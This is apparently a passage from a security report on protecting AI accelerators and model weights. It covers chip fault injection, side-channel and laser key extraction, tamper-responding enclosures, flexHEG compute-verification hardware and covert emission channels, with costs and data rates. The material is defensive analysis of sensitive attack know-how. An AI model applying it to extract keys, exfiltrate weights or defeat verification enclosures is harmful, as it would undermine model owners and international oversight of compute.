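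The equipment reset the processor and tried again about every three seconds, and between one in 500 and one in 800 attempts succeeded. The average wait for a success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3.

Their code then ran on the root of trust. They labelled it as version 255, for which the formula requires no hashing, which gave them the starting secret. With it, they could calculate the Zen 3 chip's signing key for every possible firmware version. A firmware update cannot restore trust in a chip whose starting secret has leaked, so customers have to reject that individual chip. On a Zen 2 machine, the researchers also installed firmware that could decrypt a protected virtual machine's memory against its owner's policy. The virtual machine's fingerprint stays the same, so the owner's attestation check would still succeed.

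An attacker who owns any CPU of these generations can extract its key at home. The attack is harder in a guarded building. Preparing one server took the researchers almost four hours, which is too long for a technician with a few minutes but feasible for someone who takes the machine away for repair. The microcontroller fits inside a standard server and, with small changes, could repeat the attack automatically each time the server starts, though the longer start-up time might reveal it.

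More recent cases come from the RP2350, a low-cost microcontroller with built-in defences against fault injection. Its maker, Raspberry Pi, offered a prize for extracting a secret from it. According to the company's *Security through transparency*, nobody had succeeded by the first deadline. The company extended the contest, doubled the prize to $20,000 and received four valid entries, all of which required physical access. One winner, Aedan Cullen, disturbed the chip while it was reading its fuses at power-on, which restored debugging access that the settings had disabled. A later research paper, *Security through Transparency*, describes five attacks on the chip using voltage, electromagnetic pulses or lasers.

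### Memory that keeps its contents

Programmers often keep keys in on-chip SRAM because it loses its data almost immediately when the power goes off. *SRAM Has No Chill* presents Volt Boot, an attack that prevents this loss. Many chips power their memory and processor cores through separate pins. The attacker uses a bench power supply to hold the memory's pin at its normal voltage while the rest of the chip restarts, then starts their own software and reads the memory. The researchers tried this on three Arm-based chips and recovered data from caches, registers and other internal memory with 100 per cent accuracy. When they instead tried cooling a chip, the older method for preserving data in main memory, about half the bits they read were wrong, which is no better than guessing.

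Volt Boot works only if the chip does not clear its memory at start-up and the attacker can run software on it afterwards. The researchers exclude devices that are permanently locked against new software. Many chips do not clear their memory because clearing a large memory delays start-up. Designers have another reason not to clear it when a chip derives keys from manufacturing variation, because those keys depend on the memory's unaltered start-up pattern.

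### Measuring the chip while it computes

Side channels such as power use and radiation let an attacker test guesses about a secret one small piece at a time. Trying every value of a 256-bit key is hopeless, but an attacker who can test each of its 32 bytes separately needs at most 32 × 256 = 8,192 guesses. The difficulty is getting measurements clean enough to recognise the right guess.

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this approach to recover model weights from NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. A neural network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results step by step:

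*s<sub>j</sub>* = *s*<sub>*j*−1</sub> + *w<sub>j</sub>x<sub>j</sub>*

If the attacker knows the input *x<sub>j</sub>* and the previous sum, the weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is the only unknown. They try each plausible value, about 35,000 for a 16-bit weight, and predict how many bits in the chip would change. The right value gives the prediction that best matches the radiation measured over millions of runs. The attacker can then compute the new sum and move on to the next weight.

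On the Jetson Nano, the team recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of an image-recognition network. This took up to 20 million recordings, ten days of collection and about six minutes of calculation per weight. On the newer Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters from one layer. They did not extract a whole model. They considered doing so beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

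The method scales badly to a frontier model. The team needed five minutes for each 8-bit weight. At that rate, a terabyte of weights, or a trillion of them, would take about 9.5 million years on one graphics card, or nearly ten years on a million cards. Better analysis might reduce this considerably, but a state that can place a probe next to the chip would do better to look for a key.

### Lasers through the back of the chip

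Silicon lets infrared light through, so an attacker can examine a chip from behind, without the metal layers in the way. Large processors usually sit face down in their package, with the back towards the heat sink. In laser logic state imaging, the attacker scans the back with a laser and analyses the reflected light. Transistors that are on produce a stronger signal than those that are off, so one scan shows whether each memory cell in the area holds a 1 or a 0. *Trojan Awakener* (2021) cites earlier work that used such images and machine learning to extract a key from a microcontroller's SRAM without first working out the chip's layout.

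The scan takes much longer than a clock cycle, so the data has to stay unchanged throughout. Attackers usually need to stop the clock to ensure this, but not always. *Automatic Extraction of Secrets from the Transistor Jungle using Laser-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) notes that some encryption circuits leave the key in their registers for as long as the device has power.

A laser can also change bits. Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, attacked an improved version of the RP2350 with its glitch detector set to maximum sensitivity. He first located the register that controls debugging access by photographing the faint infrared light that transistors give off when they switch. He then had to scan only about 0.006 per cent of the chip's logic area for places where a laser pulse would turn bits on. Pulses at two spots there, 1.7 micrometres apart, turned debugging back on. After calibration,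 this took as little as five seconds, and he went on to read a 128-bit test secret.

Plin tested only one chip, and preparing it required cutting into the package. His equipment cost about $250,000. Simpler laser attacks need much cheaper equipment. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of home-built systems at under €1,000.

### Imaging fuses with an ion beam

A focused ion beam can cut away material on a chip, deposit new metal connections and produce images. Zonenberg and colleagues used one to read the RP2350's antifuses. Before their work, the known way to see the punctured insulation was to cut out each bit and examine it under a more powerful type of electron microscope. They estimate that reading a 256-bit key with the older method would cost over half a million dollars.

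Zonenberg and colleagues' method identifies punctured fuses without needing to see the hole. The beam deposits electric charge on the exposed contacts. Where a fuse is punctured, the charge drains away and the contact looks bright, while the other contacts stay charged and look dark. The team needed a day of preparation and a few hours at the machine, which outsiders can rent at a university for about $200 an hour, or roughly twice that with an operator. They had to practise on blank chips first, but the attack used up only one target chip.

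Each contact serves two fuses, so the image shows only whether at least one of them is punctured. If the neighbouring fuses are blank, as the researchers expect in many products, the attacker gets the complete key. Owners of existing chips can prevent this by storing the opposite of each key bit in the neighbouring fuse, because every pair then reads as 1, but the researchers expect attackers to learn to read the two fuses separately.

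Ion beams work on unpowered chips, and fuses keep their contents after a chip fails, so a thief can extract keys from a discarded or spare accelerator. Lasers and electromagnetic probes are more useful for keys that exist only while a machine is running, and an attacker who owns the building can keep the machine running for as long as the attack takes.

### How much of this applies to current accelerators

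None of these experiments used a data-centre accelerator. There appears to be no public information on how NVIDIA's current accelerators physically store their keys, so any estimate of the cost of extracting a key is an inference from other chips.

The AMD attack is the closest case, because confidential computing on an accelerator also relies on the server's CPU. It covered Zen 1 to Zen 3, and its results may not carry over to later generations. Horvath and colleagues expect their electromagnetic method to extend to large GPUs with more probes and at greater cost, but they did not test this. The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor (NVIDIA's name for a processing block), the Orin Nano has eight, and data-centre chips have many more. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that so much parallel work often leaves an attacker with only aggregate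 information, such as how much memory a program uses. They also think Volt Boot could work on AI accelerators, although researchers have shown it only on general-purpose processors.

Smaller transistors make optical attacks harder. *Benchmarking at the Frontier of Hardware Security* (2020) puts the resolution of the best optical probes at about 200 nanometres and cites a successful attack on a 28-nanometre chip. On a denser chip, one laser spot covers more circuitry and the signals blur together. The attacker must also find the right place among billions of transistors. Zonenberg and colleagues expect the physical effect they used on fuses in a 40-nanometre chip to apply to many other manufacturers and generations.

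Unlike these researchers, a state can buy accelerators to practise on and hire people who diagnose faults in new chips for a living. Laser probes and ion beams come from the failure-analysis industry, which has to find faults in the latest chips as well as old ones. A defender planning for OC5 should assume that the state can extract a key from an accelerator in its own laboratory, even though nobody has published what this would cost.

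### Sensors and redundant checks

Many secure chips monitor their own voltage and clock, and erase secrets or shut down if either is abnormal. This would make the $42 attack harder. Buhren and Krachenfels describe an NVIDIA patent in which circuits with separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage. They consider it promising, but warn that some voltage drops may cause a fault without triggering a given detector. An electromagnetic pulse can also cause a fault without tampering with the power supply, so moving the voltage regulator into the chip would not be enough either.

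In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Khalaj Monfared and colleagues (2025) lowered a chip's voltage so quickly that the chip stopped and its clock and voltage sensors failed to raise the alarm, while the memory kept its contents. They then recovered secret bits by laser imaging and measuring the chip's electrical impedance. Researchers responded with circuits that clear keys faster because they do not wait for the clock. By September 2026 there was another attack, *Chypothermia* (2026), in which the attacker warms the chip again while its clock is still frozen and then reads the retained data.

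Redundancy means storing or checking the same thing several times, so that a single fault is not enough to defeat a protection. The RP2350 stores the setting that disables debugging in eight copies and obeys it if at least three are set, so an attacker would have to clear six copies at once. But a single register can override this setting while the chip is running, and its bits have no such protection. Plin changed two of those bits without changing any of the eight copies. He concludes that redundancy has to cover the whole path from the stored setting to the circuit that enforces it. Software could not have stopped him completely, because the chip has a rescue mode in which the owner's software never starts.

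### Splitting a secret into shares

Masking protects against power and electromagnetic measurements. The chip splits each secret bit into several random shares and calculates only with those shares. With three shares, for example, it picks two at random and chooses the third so that all three together give the secret bit, while any two reveal nothing about it. The chip picks new random shares for every run, so the attacker cannot simply average the measurements of one share.

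A simple model shows why this can be so effective. Write each share *x<sub>i</sub>* as +1 or −1, so that the product of all *d* shares is the secret. The attacker measures each share with some random noise of variance *σ*<sup>2</sup>. The noise has an average of zero and is independent for each share. Multiplying the *d* measurements gives a result whose average is the secret, +1 or −1, but whose variance is

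(1 + *σ*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>*d*</sup> − 1

Averaging over *N* runs divides this variance by *N*. To tell +1 from −1 with reasonable confidence, the attacker needs a standard error of about one third, and therefore

*N* ≈ 9 × [(1 + *σ*<sup>2</sup>)<sup>*d*</sup> − 1]

When the measurement is very noisy, with *σ*<sup>2</sup> at 100, the attacker needs about 900 runs without masking, 92,000 with two shares and 9.3 million with three. Each further share multiplies the number of runs by about a hundred, while the defender's extra work grows much more slowly. If *σ*<sup>2</sup> is only 0.01, one run is enough in all three cases.

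Masking therefore depends on noise, but laser imaging provides a nearly noise-free picture of all the shares at once. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) describes an attack that images the registers holding the shares and narrows the key to two candidates. The attacker can then identify the right one using a known message and its encrypted version. Masking also depends on each share leaking separately. If the circuit accidentally combines two shares, for instance by overwriting one with the other, a single measurement may reveal both.

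Raspberry Pi's second challenge for the RP2350, which began in July 2025, concerned side-channel attacks. *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) reports that the organisers had received no winning entry by 2 September 2026. This is modest evidence that side-channel defences can work on cheap hardware. The paper also presents its own results, which the organisers have not endorsed, and criticises one of the two winning conditions as unclear.

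An accelerator that masks a model's weights by splitting each one into two shares has to do at least twice as many multiplications, and few operators would give up half their computing capacity. Masking makes more sense for the small circuits that handle keys.

### Separate keys and shared keys

A state can probably open a chip, so it matters how much it gains from opening one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that opening a chip costs $20,000 and that an AI company has 100,000 chips. If each chip has its own key, extracting all the keys costs 100,000 × $20,000 = $2 billion, twice the budget of an OC5 operation. But if the chips all share one key, the attacker can compromise every chip by extracting that key for $20,000, which is known as a class break.

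The $2 billion is probably too high, because the first chip is the most expensive to attack. Zonenberg and colleagues spent about three days working out where the RP2350 stores each bit, which nobody has to repeat. Even so, attacking each additional chip takes time and usually destroys it. Separate keys are therefore a strong defence against an attacker who needs many chips, such as a state that wants to falsify the records of a whole data centre. They also let the owner block one stolen key without replacing the others.

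Zonenberg and colleagues therefore recommend separate keys, or designs that need no valuable secret in the chip. A chip that only checks signatures can use a public key, which is useless to a thief, but an accelerator that has to prove its identity or decrypt weights still needs a secret.

Separate keys give the weights much less protection, because the company loads the same model onto many machines and the attacker needs only one copy. With the key from a single chip, the attacker can impersonate that chip and request the weights from the owner, unless the owner notices that the chip is missing. If the attacker can open a running chip that holds the key to the whole encrypted file, they can decrypt the weights without requesting them. Either attack costs $20,000, regardless of how many chips the company has.

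The company could give each accelerator only its part of the model, encrypted with a key unique to that accelerator. A terabyte of weights fits on thirteen H100s, so the attacker would have to open thirteen chips that together hold the full model. At the assumed price of $20,000 per chip, that comes to $260,000.

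## Enclosures that detect tampering and erase keys

An attacker can open thirteen chips for $260,000 only if they can get probes, lasers or ion beams to the bare silicon. A tamper-responding enclosure is a box that is supposed to erase the secrets inside before an attacker reaches the silicon. Banks have used small ones for decades, but an AI server is harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat and needs more repairs.

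### Resisting, showing and responding to tampering

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between tamper resistance, evidence, detection and response. Tamper resistance makes physical access slow and laborious, for instance by potting (casting a circuit in hard resin). A broken seal is tamper evidence. In tamper detection, sensors recognise an intrusion as it happens, and erasing the keys is a tamper response.

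Entrust's manual *Physical Security* describes a small security device that combines several of these, with epoxy around the electronics and a seal on the case. The epoxy would also show cuts, but nobody can inspect it without breaking the seal.

An attacker who owns the building has unlimited time to cut through resin and can ignore a seal. Tamper response, which erases the keys, still works against this attacker if the sensors detect the intrusion.

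### How a hardware security module works

A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer that stores keys and does the calculations that need them, so the keys never have to leave its enclosure. Banks use HSMs to check customers' PINs. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, explains the design using the IBM 4758, the leading commercial model of the early 2000s.

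An HSM keeps its most important keys in static memory, which loses its contents without power. A battery supplies that power when the machine is off. In the earliest modules, the supply ran through switches on the lid, so opening the lid cut the power and erased the keys. Attackers could avoid the switches by cutting through the case elsewhere.

The IBM 4758 has a mesh around its electronics, made of a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conducting paths. IBM cast the sheet in a chemically similar material, so an attacker cutting into it has trouble finding the conductors. A circuit inside continuously measures the paths. If a drill breaks one, the reading changes and the circuit erases the key memory. Other data in the module can remain if it was encrypted with the erased key.

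The module also needs temperature sensors, because memory without power loses its contents more slowly in the cold. Static memory can hold data for several seconds below about −20 °C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze the module, cut the power, break through the mesh and move the memory chips to another machine. Better modules treat extreme cold as an attack. They also have radiation alarms, since radiation can burn the contents into the memory.

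Long use can also make memory retain keys after power is removed. In one module that had run with the same master keys for some years, about 90 per cent of the memory bits that had held the keys returned to their old values at power-up, which was enough to recover them.

Attackers have defeated some meshes too. An earlier IBM design used loops of thin wire in epoxy. An attacker can slowly sandblast the epoxy away until the wires are visible, then bridge them before cutting. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov used acid and masking to expose a live, battery-powered chip with this kind of protection.

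Anderson and his students attacked the 4758 from 2000 to 2005. They never found a way through its hardware, but they did find that a programmer with access to the host computer could send a series of permitted commands that made the banking application leak PINs or keys. In 2019, two other researchers found a memory error in a different manufacturer's HSM that let them install their own firmware and download all the device's secrets. An enclosure doesn't protect against attacks through the machine's normal connections, and an AI server runs far more software than an HSM.

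### What FIPS 140-3 Levels 3 and 4 require

FIPS 140 is the American government's standard for cryptographic devices. Its current version, FIPS 140-3, came into force in 2019 and takes most of its requirements from the international standard ISO 19790. Level 3 requires a strong case or hard coating, and a circuit that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover or door. The device must also either have built-in protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages or pass tests showing that they do not compromise it. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction, active protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages, and defences against fault injection.

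Staat and colleagues give examples certified under the previous version of the standard. Amazon's key-management HSM, at Level 3, has a hard metal case with a removable cover and an internal tamper switch. The IBM 4767, at Level 4, has a mesh and sensors for voltage and temperature. Anderson calls the gap between Levels 3 and 4 huge and says experts could often easily attack Level 3 devices. IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, and the standard adopted the first three unchanged and made the sixth its Level 4.

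Critics of the earlier versions complained that certification did not cover attacks through software errors or permitted commands, and missed some side channels. Certification also does not measure what an attack would cost a state. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted only four devices on sale with a Level 4 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of these devices but thought it unclear how well the devices would resist a state.

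One of them is a whole server. HashiCorp's partner page *Private Machines* advertises it as safe from unauthorised access "even with physical access and even when compelled". That claim goes well beyond what any certificate establishes, but the server is still evidence that a Level 4 enclosure can be larger than a plug-in card.

### Alternatives to the battery-powered mesh

Batteries wear out, and a module whose battery fails has to erase its keys. A physical unclonable function (PUF), the technique that derives a chip's key from its SRAM, can avoid this by deriving a key from the enclosure instead. Neighbouring conductors in a mesh store a little electric charge, in amounts that differ from one mesh to the next. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes how the device measures this pattern at start-up and derives from it a key that decrypts the other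 keys. Drilling through the mesh while the power is off changes the pattern, so the device derives the wrong key. Vincent Immler and colleagues built covers of this kind from ordinary flexible circuit boards.

Heat also changes the pattern, so the device has to correct small errors. If it corrects too many, it may correct the damage from a fine drill. The part of the pattern that a hole destroys must be hard to guess. If a hole left only 40 bits unknown, the attacker would have about a trillion possibilities to try, which is easy for a state.

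Like an SRAM key, the enclosure's key needs other protection while the device is running. Petrie and Aarne warn that deriving the key may take seconds, which would be too slow to catch some attacks, and suggest adding active sensors that respond in closer to a millisecond. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes that the device keep checking the enclosure after deriving the key.

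An inertial HSM, a design by Jan Götte and Björn Scheuermann, has a mesh that spins around the electronics. The mesh can be coarser than a stationary one because the attacker has to work on a moving target. At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a point 10 centimetres from the axis moves at about 10 metres per second. Its acceleration is

*a* = *ω*<sup>2</sup>*r*

where *ω* is the speed of rotation and *r* the distance from the axis. That comes to roughly 110 times gravity. If the attacker slows the mesh by 1 per cent, the acceleration falls by 2 per cent, which a cheap sensor on the mesh can detect. The price is a motor and bearings that must run for years without stopping.

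Staat and colleagues fill a metal case with radio waves. Antennas inside measure how the waves reflect off everything in the case, and any new object changes the result. The reflections are so complex that an attacker cannot practically work out how to compensate for the change. This method could suit existing servers because it needs only a few antennas and lets the owner open the case for repairs, then take a new reference measurement.

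The team used a robot to push needles through holes in the lid. In an empty metal box, the system reliably detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. In a running server, with its fans and temperature swings, it reliably detected 1-millimetre needles over ten days at a depth of 40 millimetres, almost half the server's height of 9 centimetres. Some parts of a case may also be blind spots that need more antennas. Petrie and Aarne point out that the tests used only metal probes, so they do not show how well the system detects plastic or glass tools.

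### The race between the intruder and the erasure

Suppose the mesh is 2 centimetres from the chip and the device erases its key one millisecond after an alarm. A tool would need to cross the gap at 20 metres per second to reach the chip first, which an ordinary drill cannot do. A careful attacker instead stops the alarm from going off, for example by bridging the mesh's wires, or preserves the memory after its power fails, for example by freezing the memory chips. In the Chypnosis attack, researchers stopped a chip before its own sensors could respond.

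Such attacks take practice, which a state can get by buying copies of the enclosure, X-raying them, cutting them apart and ruining dozens before it touches the one with the secret inside. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) calls the attacker's access to more than one chip a fundamental problem of tamper protection. For a bare chip, bunniestudios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars' worth of equipment could extract a key from a previously studied design within days, for tens of thousands of dollars. No comparable public figure exists for a Level 4 enclosure around an accelerator.

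How much practice helps depends on the state's goal. To steal the weights, it needs to open only one enclosure. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and 30 servers hold the same model, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96 per cent. To secretly falsify a data centre's records, the state must succeed every time. Even with a 99 per cent success rate, its chance of opening 100 enclosures without an alarm is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 per cent.

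Both calculations assume that attempts are independent and that the owner of the weights does not react. An owner who learns of the first alarm can stop sending keys to the site, so the enclosures should regularly report that they are intact. Petrie and Aarne suggest treating a missing report as a reason to investigate.

### Fitting an AI server into the box

**Heat.** A PCIe slot can supply a card with at most 75 watts. An NVIDIA B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat. The 72 accelerators in a GB200 NVL72 rack therefore produce up to 86 kilowatts, and the whole rack draws about 120 kilowatts.

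A mesh between the chip and its cooler would have to conduct heat extremely well. The temperature difference across a sheet is

Δ*T* = *Pt* / *kA*

where *P* is the heat, *t* the thickness, *k* the thermal conductivity and *A* the area. For 1,200 watts passing through 16 square centimetres of ordinary plastic a tenth of a millimetre thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre and degree, the difference would be 375 °C. The mesh has to go outside the cooler instead, which means that air or liquid must cross it.

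Removing 86 kilowatts of heat takes about 2 litres of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C. The pipes for this need large openings in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the liquid in a closed loop inside the enclosure and passing only its heat to a second loop at the boundary. For air cooling, they propose a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, with radio sensing to detect changes in the foam's shape.

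**Links.** Optical fibres are easier to pass through the enclosure than copper cables. In the radio experiment, holes 2.5 millimetres wide made almost no difference to the shielding, because the waves were 3 to 14 centimetres long. Data on the fibres still needs encryption, because an attacker can tap them outside the enclosure. An enclosure around the whole rack keeps the fast copper links between accelerators inside. If each server tray has its own enclosure, these links cross the boundary and need encryption too. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin rack provides this encryption.

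**Repairs.** Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100 accelerators, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware problems. At that rate, a rack of 72 accelerators would have roughly ten hardware interruptions a year. Each one that required opening the rack would expose all 72 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing in spare accelerators and leaving broken ones in place. This is easier in NVIDIA's rack, where the accelerators connect through central switches, than in Google's grid of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between others. Smaller enclosures need opening less often, but each has to fit a particular server design.

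**False alarms.** Anderson describes the trade-off between false and missed alarms, and says temperature causes the most trouble. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40 °C, and some of the modules his team bought online had erased themselves before they arrived.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a large training run. With eight accelerators per enclosure, 16,000 accelerators need 2,000 enclosures. If each enclosure had one false alarm every ten years, the operator could expect about 30 during a 54-day run. Losing a key is tolerable if the operator can restore it and continue from a saved copy of the model. Destroying the hardware each time would cost much more. The ten-day radio test is too short to show whether an enclosure can achieve a rate of one false alarm every ten years. Even ten days without a false alarm would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only rates above about one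 every three days.

**Data in accelerator memory.** Erasing the key does not erase weights that the accelerator has already decrypted. Accelerator memory is a form of DRAM, and Anderson notes that modern DRAM can keep its contents for several seconds without power, or longer when cold. The weights could therefore remain readable briefly after the accelerator is switched off, although an attacker would still have to reach the memory inside the package or restart the accelerator without clearing its memory.

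Overwriting the memory first would be safer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move about 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting it would take at least 27 milliseconds, much longer than erasing a 32-byte key. The accelerator would need power throughout, but at 1,200 watts it would use about 32 joules, a modest amount to store inside the enclosure. Ensuring that the accelerator still executes the command during an attack is harder. Encrypting the accelerator's memory would avoid this problem, because the device would then only have to erase the key.

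### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a system called flexHEG that would let states prove to each other how they use AI chips. It puts one or more accelerators and a "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure. The processor's design would be open source, so all parties could inspect it for backdoors.

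The guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions passing through, and it encrypts and signs whatever leaves. Suppose a state has promised not to train a model with more than a certain number of calculations. The guarantee processors in the cluster first establish encrypted connections, which let each one identify the machines taking part. They then count the calculations and attach signed records to the data that the accelerators exchange. Afterward, they can certify that the total stayed within the limit without revealing the model or even the exact total.

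The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, for instance by blocking a training run that exceeds the limit. A chosen number of parties, such as several states, would have to sign any change to the rules. The processor could also stop the accelerator if its owner did not install an update every three months. When the enclosure detects tampering, it wipes the secrets on both chips and can also disable the accelerator permanently. The detection system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

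Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for an early version is the network card that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. A third party could modify or replace the card without redesigning the accelerator. They estimate that deployment could take two to four years if integration goes smoothly, after a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. If manufacturers instead built the system into new accelerators, these would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier development.

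The first report says the enclosures must resist "even highly-motivated nation states" and expresses confidence that some version of the proposal is feasible, though early versions may have to compromise on security. The second report says that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Resistance to states is therefore a design goal that no existing enclosure is known to meet. A state that helps to design the enclosure could also leave a subtle weakness in it, such as a spot vulnerable to a particular laser.

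### When tamper evidence is enough

Petrie and Aarne argue that verification does not require an enclosure that erases its keys. A state that wants others to believe it is keeping an agreement has to hide its cheating, so an enclosure that shows marks of tampering may be enough. If the state has opened 1 per cent of its enclosures and inspectors check 300 at random, the chance that they pick none of the opened ones is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, about 5 per cent. This assumes that inspectors recognise every opened enclosure they check, but seals used in nuclear monitoring have reportedly been defeated.

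Evidence of tampering can't enforce promises about future use, because a state can leave the agreement openly, remove the guarantee processors and keep the accelerators. To keep the accelerators from being used this way, the enclosure would have to disable them before the intruder reached the controls. A PUF could do this by making an accelerator's firmware unreadable after an intrusion. But a single leaked copy of that firmware, perhaps from one of the manufacturer's employees, could make every opened accelerator usable again, which would be a class break.

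### Prototypes and an opposing view

There is little public evidence so far on how well these enclosures protect AI hardware. The start-up TamperSec is developing one for this purpose. In a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that the product prevents changes at the nanometre scale, but gives no test results. Independent attempts to break the enclosure would be more informative than this claim.

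A more drastic prototype is designed to destroy the chip. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs*, a 2025 BSides Las Vegas talk linked to the flexHEG community, reports eight tests of small explosive charges on an older NVIDIA accelerator. Four destroyed the chip. In the others, the chip came loose, stayed intact or showed no clear damage. The tests did not include a tamper sensor to set off the charges, and the speaker accepts that a product would need permits and safe containment. Few operators would want such a device with hundreds of false alarms a year across a large data centre.

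In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that unguarded enclosures will provide full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, "if ever". His working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, treats seals and PUFs as useful extra layers and proposes that cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment. He agrees that an attacker can practise in secret on replicas, but argues that on the real system they would have to defeat every layer at once, each time, without being noticed.

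In a guarded building that the defender controls, the enclosure only has to delay an intruder until guards arrive, and its alarm shows them which server to go to. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues already call for shielded racks around the systems that hold the weights. The racks are meant to block radio emissions, but Staat and colleagues' method of detecting tampering also needs a metal case, so a defender might be able to add it to the same racks.

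## Emissions, hidden channels and limits on data leaving the site

The SL5 draft calls for shielded racks because a running computer gives off radio waves, sound and heat, and draws a varying amount of power. Each can carry information through a wall, bypassing locks and guards. A defender can rarely stop these leaks completely, but can try to keep them too slow for an attacker to extract the model weights.

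### Accidental leaks and deliberate transmitters

Intelligence agencies first encountered this problem in equipment that no one had designed or altered to leak information. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts how America's National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies discovered that old computer monitors and their cables gave off radio waves. In 1985, the researcher Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone with an antenna in a van could reconstruct the picture on a monitor from outside the building. The NSA's codename TEMPEST now refers to the field of controlling such emissions. Later researchers recovered encryption keys from the high-pitched sound of a computer's components, and a conversation from tiny changes in the brightness of a light bulb hundreds of metres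 away.

Accidental leaks still turn up in ordinary equipment. *Keystroke Detection by Exploiting Unintended RF Emission from Repaired USB Keyboards* (2025) describes one, and cites a 2022 paper on using a GPU's emissions to learn about neural networks from a distance and through obstacles.

With an accidental leak, the listener can record only what the machine happens to emit. Such leaks are more useful for stealing keys than weights, because a key is short and the computer uses it repeatedly, which lets the listener average many recordings. The experiments that recovered weights from small models needed a probe next to the chip. Outside the fence, the signal is weaker and mixes with the emissions of thousands of other chips.

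The danger is greater when the attacker also controls the sender, because they can then choose a quiet frequency, repeat faint signals and add error correction. The result is a covert channel, a hidden path for deliberately sending data past the monitored links. The sender may be a transmitter hidden in altered hardware, but malicious software on ordinary hardware is sometimes enough. An air gap, which means disconnecting the computer from all outside networks, does not prevent covert channels.

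In a guarded building, an attacker needs a sender in the servers and a receiver within range. An attacker who owns the building can put receivers anywhere, including inside the walls. This attacker may not need to steal weights but may want to deceive inspectors, for instance by letting chips that should be isolated work together on an undeclared training run.

### How fast hidden channels can be

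The fastest radio channel MIRI knows of that uses only unmodified hardware comes from a computer's main memory. A clock signal times the memory and radiates at its own frequency, and every memory access slightly changes the strength of that radiation. *BitJabber* (Zhan, Zhang and Koutsoukos, 2020) used a program that accesses memory at several different rates, each representing a different group of bits. A cheap radio receiver can distinguish the rates. The program needs no special privileges on the computer.

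With the antenna close to the machine, the channel carried 300,000 bits per second with an error rate under 1 per cent. It carried 100,000 bits per second through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. The fastest earlier channel in the paper's comparison used the light on a hard drive and reached 4,000 bits per second, but it required a line of sight between the light and the receiver.

A metal case reduced the range to about 3 metres, while a case with a glass side allowed more than 8 metres. Both test machines were desktops with DDR3 memory, which is two generations older than the memory in current servers. The experiments took place in offices, and the result may not carry over to a data hall where many identical machines radiate at similar frequencies. Yu, Fu and colleagues criticise most earlier work on memory emissions for assuming ideal radio conditions and stationary equipment.

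An attacker does not always need their own receiver. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) describes how to make a computer's emissions look like signals from LoRa, a long-range radio standard. LoRa receivers already in use around the world can pick them up through thick concrete, at greater distances and higher data rates than in earlier work. A defender who searches the surroundings for suspicious antennas might therefore find only legitimate equipment.

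Hidden hardware can send data out by many other paths. Most of the figures below come from MIRI's survey, and the slowest come from the comparison by Zhan and colleagues.

| Path | Bits per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radio from memory | 300,000 | Software only, antenna close to a desktop computer |
| Power line | 1,000 | Software only |
| Power line | Several million | With a power-line modem |
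| Sound in air | 800,000 at 0.7 m; 180,000 at 6 m | Purpose-built ultrasonic devices |
| Sound in metal | 17 million | Ultrasonic devices on 6 cm of steel |
| Sound in water | 4 million | Across layers of steel and water, not along a pipe |
| Electrical signal in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands | Estimate, no experiment |
| Vibration of an optical fibre | Around a million or more | Estimate for optimised equipment |
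| Magnetic field | 40 | Software only, 1.5 m, through a metal cage |
| Heat | 0.002 | Software only, two computers side by side |

The fibre estimate is for a fibre used as a vibration sensor, which can work over kilometres. A hidden fibre with its own transmitter would be far worse, because a 400-gigabit transceiver, an ordinary component in AI data centres, could send a terabyte in 20 seconds. Fibres are less than a millimetre thick, so an attacker who owns the building can hide one in almost any solid object.

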